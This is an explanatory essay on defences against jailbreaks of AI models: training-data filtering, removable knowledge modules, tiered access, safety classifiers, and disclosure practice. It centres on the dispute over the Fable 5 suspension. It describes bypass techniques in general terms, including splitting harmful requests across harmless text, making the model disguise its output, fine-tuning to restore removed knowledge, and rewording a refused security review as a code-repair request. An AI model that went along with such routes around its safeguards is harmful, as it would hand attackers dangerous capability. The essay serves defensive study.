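The separation held, since no third party's text reached the privileged model, and there was no tool call for a policy to check. CaMeL's labels would have made no difference, because the answer came from the user's request and the model's own training, and only the user read it. The answer is harmful because of its content. The developer could also label the user's message as untrusted, but then the assistant would have no instructions to follow.

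Ordinary rules can still stop a hostile user when the harm comes from an action the system takes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. A customer might try to talk it into returning somebody else's order. The shop can prevent this by limiting the chatbot's tools to the logged-in customer's account, because no wording can get around that limit.

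A customer might also get the chatbot to insult the shop, in which case the answer itself is the harm. A classifier could check whether each message is about furniture. But it judges the message as a whole, so a customer can get a forbidden question past it by adding one about sofas. A stricter design compares each message with a list of requests the shop has prepared for, and carries out only those. A customer may be able to fool the matching, but every request on the list is safe. However, the chatbot also rejects any reasonable question its developers didn't think of.

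A furniture shop may accept that, but a general assistant is useful because nobody has to list its answers in advance. Its developer therefore needs a different structural defence. The main candidates are changing what the model knows and who can use it.

### A model that never learned the answer

A jailbreak gives a user access to abilities the model already has. If the model never learned how to make a weapon, a jailbreak is much less useful to someone trying to make one.

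In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the final phase, and kept about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

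The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, so the researchers dropped any that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a separate test, they scored each possible answer without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

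The filtered models might still have had the knowledge without showing it, so the researchers fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of papers about biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. The models resisted this training throughout, while earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid Circuit Breakers, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

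The filter did much less when the attacker supplied the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breakers fixed this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information with a search tool could read it themselves. That is reasonable for a single fact, but a capable model might explain several papers and work out how they fit together.

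Filtering also seems to work only for precise knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because insulting someone takes no specialist knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text. If so, filtering could help against requests for virology but not for abuse.

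Someone still has to judge which documents are dangerous, and software that does this at scale makes many mistakes. But the filtering is finished before anyone can send the model a prompt, so an attacker can't keep rewording a request until the filter gets it wrong, as they can with a safety classifier.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering discards a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) notes that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was strict enough to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

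More precise filters help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

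Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, let a 254-million-parameter model train on everything but controlled where it stored what it learned. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Wikipedia articles about biology could change only the reserved part. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. The remaining articles, whose topic they treated as unknown, could change any part of the model. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

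This method handles labelling mistakes better because, once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it also absorbs much of the relevant unlabelled text. In a smaller experiment on removing knowledge of Spanish, a model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained on just under 1 million tokens of it. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% slower. The researchers expect it to fail, as filtering does, when an attacker puts the information in the prompt.

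A developer can also keep the removable part and offer two versions of the same model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules on and off gives 16 combinations from one training run. With a module off, the model had about as little knowledge of that subject as a model trained without text on it. The effect grew stronger with model size, up to the largest model tested (5 billion parameters).

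These methods require training a model from the start. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to models that had already been trained. They used a common type of model in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added new experts, trained the model to keep hazardous knowledge there, and then removed those experts. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 originally scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio. The modified version scored 32.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its general knowledge barely changed.

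After further training on 250 million tokens, the cut version scored 42.8%, while a model treated with the best rival method went back up to 78.3%. But in this procedure the developer trains the model further with the extra experts attached and removes them afterwards. The result therefore shows that the removal can last through a developer's own updates. It is much weaker evidence that the removal would hold against an attacker who downloads the cut version and trains it on biology.

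### One model under two names

A provider can also leave the knowledge in the model and restrict who can use it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, through the Project Glasswing programme.

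In April, OpenAI chose to give more people access to its cyber tools than Anthropic, which had given about 40 organisations access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams. Users who passed stricter verification could use more powerful tools, and those in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI wanted to use objective criteria, including identity checks like those used by banks, so that small organisations could qualify too.

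The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It is still cautious with its most specialised models. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first.

Once a provider has approved someone, ordinary software can enforce the decision. OpenAI ties the reduced safeguards to an approved account or project. The server checks the account, so a member of the public can't get the less restricted service by telling the model a clever story. With GPT-6.1 Terra, even an approved customer gets the standard safeguards unless the request includes a particular setting.

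Deciding whom to approve takes judgement. A criminal may have a company that looks legitimate and a genuine passport, and an honest employee may later become dishonest. Some facts are also hard to check. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

An attacker can also use an approved user's access. One way is to steal the account by phishing, and OpenAI lists hardware security keys among the things it checks before giving individuals access. Another is to hide instructions in code that the user's agent is examining. If the agent follows them, it becomes a confused deputy with unusually powerful abilities. Designs like CaMeL can help against hidden instructions, because the attacker is again someone other than the user.

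The largest gap is in the public version, Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and so the same dangerous skills. Refusal training and safety classifiers have to assess each request, and a sufficiently good jailbreak could get past both. The identity check keeps unverified people from using Mythos 5, but it doesn't stop Fable 5's users from trying to jailbreak it.

Removable modules could close much of this gap. The provider would turn the hazardous module off for the public and on for approved users, so a jailbreak of the public version would have much less to unlock. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a variant in which the model lacks the hazardous knowledge but can search a restricted database for trusted users. This relies on the weakness they found in filtered models, which can still use information in their prompts. Roland and colleagues haven't shown that their modules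 work in the largest models, or that the separation lasts through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also expect some developers to find the system too complicated.

### When honest users need the same skill

Removing knowledge from a model is similar to giving a person a passkey to protect them from phishing, because a jailbreak could still fool the model but wouldn't get a dangerous answer. Unlike giving someone a passkey, removing knowledge often takes away something that honest users need.

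Cybersecurity is the hardest case. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. The two categories in between are high-risk and low-risk "dual-use" tasks, which help both attackers and defenders. The high-risk tasks include writing exploits and breaking into systems, which companies pay professional testers to do. According to Anthropic, the difference between legitimate work and an attack is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Anthropic intends to block these tasks in Fable 5 until it can better restrict them to people it trusts.

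The text of a request can't settle that question. A tester with a contract and a thief who claims to have one may send the same words. When they do, a model that refuses more thieves will also refuse more testers, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof implies. An identity check can help because it adds information that the request doesn't contain, but it establishes who someone is more reliably than what they intend to do.

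Removing a model's hacking skill would hinder security testers as well as thieves, and perhaps ordinary programmers too. To repair a memory bug, a model has to recognise it, and recognising such bugs is a large part of finding something to exploit. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say it is still an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defence.

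Roland and colleagues trained a cybersecurity module on academic security papers and measured how well the model predicted similar text. The rest of the model still learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Their result shows that a developer can separate knowledge of security research from the rest of the model, but it leaves open whether a developer can build a model that is good at programming but bad at hacking.

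Biology seems easier to divide, but not perfectly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1 billion parameters. The models also got worse at biology questions and, to a much smaller degree, at questions on unrelated subjects. To keep a model from helping with biological weapons, a developer might accept losing some legitimate biology knowledge, especially if approved researchers could use a complete version.

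### When anyone can download the model

Identity checks and safety classifiers run on the provider's servers. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run a copy without those protections. Casper and colleagues add that the developer can't recall those copies. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too eager to please, but it would have no way to recall downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

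Missing knowledge is different because it stays missing from every copy of the model until someone puts it back. The table shows how much fine-tuning it took to bring a model's knowledge of a removed subject back to the level of an unfiltered model. "Unlearning" means trying to erase knowledge after training.

| Experiment | Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | Unlearning | 13 million |
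| | Strict filtering | 92 million |
| | Removable parameters | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1 billion parameters | Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| | Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| | Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| | Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method regularly interrupts normal training with a step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. It raised the attacker's work to 2.09 million tokens, twenty times as much as with filtering alone. But that is only about 1.5 million words, which one modern AI chip could process in minutes for a model of this size.

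The two experiments' figures for filtering differ by a factor of about 900. The likely reasons are that they used different models and subjects, and that Glarou and Jaggi chose the training settings that restored each model fastest. A real attacker would also look for efficient settings, so high figures from a less determined attack may be misleading.

Computing power is therefore a small obstacle. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a fine-tuning attack as large as those in *Deep Ignorance* would now cost about $50 for an attacker who has suitable data and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the main obstacle, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 and truly dangerous data would probably be harder to assemble.

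That protection disappears if the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict the structure and behaviour of proteins, but left all viral proteins and their close relatives out of the training data. This made the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The researchers then restored its performance for less than $80 by fine-tuning it on viral sequences from public databases.

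The comparison with passkeys fails here as well. A passkey's private key is a random number that an attacker can't look up, but much of what a filter removes from a model is still in journals and databases. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in an open model, so developers can only hope to make that fine-tuning laborious.

Open models also limit what providers of closed ones can achieve. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. Restricting who can use a closed model may therefore keep a new skill from most attackers only until an open model has it too. OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) and wants defenders to use it to strengthen their systems.

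## Is it enough to make jailbreaks expensive? Classifiers and the Fable 5 dispute

A provider that leaves dangerous knowledge in a public model can't rule out jailbreaks, but it can try to make them cost more than they are worth. Suppose an attacker spends *C* to find a jailbreak, gains *v* from each use, and can use it *n* times before the provider notices and blocks it. The attack pays only if

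*n* × *v* > *C*

Classifiers raise *C*, monitoring and quick repairs reduce *n*, and reserving the strongest abilities for approved users reduces *v*. This reasoning suits fraud and ordinary hacking, where attackers want a return on their effort. It works less well for biological weapons, because a single use could be catastrophic and the attacker may not care about the cost.

### How the classifiers work

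Anthropic builds its classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with obtaining or purifying restricted ones. A language model without refusal training writes many requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers use software to translate and reword them and add known jailbreak techniques, then train the classifiers on the results. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new examples.

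An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. An output classifier can't assess an answer written in a private code, so the researchers also train the input classifier to block requests that try to set one up.

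A lower classifier threshold blocks more harmful answers, but also more harmless ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier release. The classifiers block a large fraction of low-risk security work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and sometimes ordinary debugging. Honest programmers lose some of the model's help so that a minor jailbreak exposes little that is dangerous. A provider can soften this loss by having a weaker model answer blocked requests, as Anthropic does with the older Opus 4.8.

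### What testers found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their system, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by the researchers' estimate, and nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One attack seemed to succeed, but only because an ordinary programming error, of the kind engineers can fix completely, let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

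The early version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. The researchers then built a more practical one, which raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests, the protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the early, stricter version, so they don't show how well the practical one would resist human attackers.

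In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack a system of the same design that had a low refusal rate. The testers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Four got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work. Some attacks scattered the harmful request through harmless text. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request, which the output classifier couldn't see.

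The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they split the work into two stages. A cheaper classifier reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage can be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads only to a second check.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal values by a learned weight and adds up the results. In one of the researchers' examples, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe also partly addresses Ball and colleagues' argument that a filter much weaker than the model will miss requests the model can interpret. If the model has interpreted a disguised request correctly, the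 probe may detect the request's meaning from the model's internal values.

Training such a probe is awkward because an answer can begin harmlessly and become dangerous later. If two answers share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% score for the opening. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could learn to score the opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer. When an exchange reaches the second stage, the system combines both judgements:

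final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the first one.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Harmless and other real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
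| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in cost is large and easy to measure, but the gain in security is less certain because the final system's jailbreak rate is based on a single jailbreak. If that system were no better than the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 jailbreaks in the same number of attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The successful tester needed 30 hours, and nobody in 1,736 hours of testing found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in sufficient detail.

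A jailbreak can also make a model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find methods that do less damage to the model's performance.

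### A day's work for an expert

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique that unlocked answers about biological misuse. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique. UK AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

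The increase came from companies' work on safeguards. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and in a public competition capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Companies had concentrated that work on biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave UK AISI's figures as 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

By 2026 cyber safeguards had improved too. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing,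 often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These testers had help that criminals lack. OpenAI let them read its exact policy and the private reasoning of its safety monitor, and immediately showed them how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need longer. But expert time may become less of an obstacle. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

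UK AISI's times are shorter than the 30 hours in Anthropic's test, but the two tests used different safeguards and testers. Results depend heavily on who does the testing. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system after bounty participants had found none, although the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Seven hours is much better than 10 minutes, but it is only about a day's work. That could put off someone acting on impulse. It would hardly stop a government or an organised gang, and anyone who succeeded could share the jailbreak.

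### One jailbreak for a hundred steps

OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and tries to make them slow and costly to find. It worries less about narrow ones because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Suppose each exchange gets past the safeguards with probability *q*, independently of the others, and a single block ends the attempt. The chance of completing *m* exchanges is

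*q*^*m*

With *q* at 90% and *m* at 50, that is about 0.5%. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage because the same technique works at every step. Some of the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found for GPT-5.6 let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of skill.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak let the model complete 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, the model completed 10.0%, and after OpenAI adjusted them, it completed none. That last result covers only one jailbreak, which OpenAI had already studied, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a new one.

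Some jailbreaks will work, so providers also try to shorten how long they stay useful. OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations and can restrict or ban the account. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, even though this was a real drawback for customers who want privacy.

Even a temporary obstacle may be worth having. UK AISI argues, as OpenAI does with its "defender's window", that delaying attackers gives everyone else more time to prepare.

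### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and relied on safeguards to keep the public from using the hacking skills the model shared with Mythos 5. Before the launch, the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

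A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator soon claimed success, posting screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. But Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone had got around the restriction on cyberattacks within days.

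In *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* (2026), 0DIN, which offers a tool for testing models against known jailbreaks, counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the suspension cut the last test short. By that count, Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, but the count doesn't show whether any of the 11 unlocked something dangerous.

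Anthropic and the administration both trace the suspension to a report from a company that worked with both of them. Anthropic later identified the company as Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. 0DIN instead attributes the suspension to Pliny's post.

The security specialist Katie Moussouris described the Amazon test in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues, using open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they then asked it to fix the code. Through several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. A script that tests whether a vulnerability is gone can also show how to exploit it in code that still has it. Anthropic found that in one case the model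 had produced code that demonstrated an exploit.

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

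David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's lead official on AI, gave the government's side the next day, as Tom's Hardware reports in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). By his account, a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that the government had acted reluctantly and would lift the controls once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

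The dispute over the Amazon report may explain only part of the decision. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

### What each side meant by a fix

Sacks treated the bypass as a security flaw reported by someone trustworthy. He thought Anthropic should fix it or take the product down until it could. This didn't require Anthropic to prove that no other flaws existed. Software companies accept much the same duty when a researcher reports an SQL injection flaw, and the case for it was stronger here because only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's capabilities. Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

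Anthropic judged the bypass by the harm it could do. After reviewing the report, it found that other public models could discover the same vulnerabilities. In later tests, it found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. On this view, Fable 5 had given nobody a new ability, so there was nothing urgent to fix. Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive, keep others narrow and stop successful attacks quickly.

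Anthropic was testing its own product and losing customers because of the dispute. But Moussouris, whom the company was not paying, reached a similar conclusion. In an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, she called the result "the model working as intended". Repairing vulnerabilities is part of a coding model's job, and a model that refused to do it would leave software less secure.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was not currently possible, and that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. But Sacks had asked for only one repair. He argued that a bypass to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. That assumed the bypass reached Mythos's special abilities, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that it didn't.

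On the facts available, Anthropic has the better case about how dangerous the bypass was. The government has a reasonable point about process, because a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether a hole in its own safeguards matters, particularly when outsiders can't see how far the hole extends. Anthropic partly agrees, since it wants a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. It is harder to establish whether Amodei refused a request outright. Sacks says he did, and Anthropic didn't mention such a request in its 12 June statement.

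### What the repair achieved

Anthropic then made the repair Sacks had wanted. It worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

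Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the original and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Those requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's tests. Blocking them on Fable 5 therefore does little to stop an attacker from finding these particular flaws. It makes sense mainly as a precaution, in case the same technique could unlock a capability that only Fable 5 has.

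Anthropic's patch was closer to a new rule in a spam filter than to a parameterised query, which closes an SQL injection hole completely. The patch was 99% effective against one known hole, but it made the product slightly worse for honest users, and it was still unclear how many similar holes remained. Such a patch may still be worth having, since this one took under three weeks to train and release.

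The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 the next month suggests that it was not demanding perfect resistance to jailbreaks. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol became public after Washington lifted its restrictions on access, even though UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks within hours. The newsletter described this as the same pattern that had forced Fable 5 offline. GPT-5.6's jailbreaks seemed worse, because they were universal and Amazon's was narrow. But OpenAI had worked to block the reported ones before launch, which is roughly what Sacks said Anthropic had refused to do. A rule that developers must fix every jailbreak they know about would explain both decisions. It would also reward developers more for fixing known attacks than for making new ones hard to find.

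### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to find its level.

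| Axis | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | One technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Success on the first or second try |
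| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | A technique that is already public |

The first two axes correspond to what the attacker gains in the inequality, and the last two to what the attacker has to spend. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the technique, but they can't lower it.

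Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have scored well above zero. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

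A jailbreak's CJS level depends from the start on what other people's tools can do, whereas the usual base score for a software flaw describes the flaw itself. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System sets that score from 0 to 10, according to how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage that could do. Log4Shell's base score has stayed at 10 even after patches and scanners became available. Assessors can add a separate adjustment for current threats, which leaves the base score unchanged.

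That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, and by Anthropic's account the Amazon bypass would be CJS-0. But if several companies release slightly stronger models in turn, each new jailbreak may add little to what the previous model already offered. All of them could score low while the abilities available to attackers grow substantially. The scale would also have supported Anthropic's position in the dispute that led to it, so an outside body would be a more convincing judge than the company whose model is at fault.

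### Reporting a jailbreak

A provider can only block a jailbreak it knows about, so how long an attacker can use one depends partly on whether honest researchers report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many companies offer no proper way to report jailbreaks, and that those that do usually demand silence and grade the reports themselves. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to several companies, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers.

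OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and let the company judge severity by criteria they can't see. The agreement can bar them from discussing a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it. It may also stop them from warning other companies, even though one technique often works on several models. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes how difficult it was to report such a jailbreak to several companies with different procedures, or none.

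Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automatic reply. Companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record that they knew of a danger could later help someone sue them.

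Google argues that jailbreaks don't suit disclosure programmes because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 repair supports their claim for known techniques. UK AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 is closer to Google's view, since there were still jailbreaks to find after each round of repairs.

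Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5's cyber safeguards is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks. Because Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction is still closed, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the company opened the cyber one because of the pressure it faced in June.

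They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer at once. Researchers could publish a general account after a limited time, but the full prompts and harmful answers would stay private. The clearinghouse would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the centre's existing process.

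When a company publishes a fix for an SQL injection flaw, its customers need to know so that they can install it. But users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so they gain less from the technical details of a jailbreak, and attackers may be able to adapt a published technique to get around the fix. The public would benefit more from the statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, which would show how many serious jailbreaks each model has had and how long its developer took to fix them.
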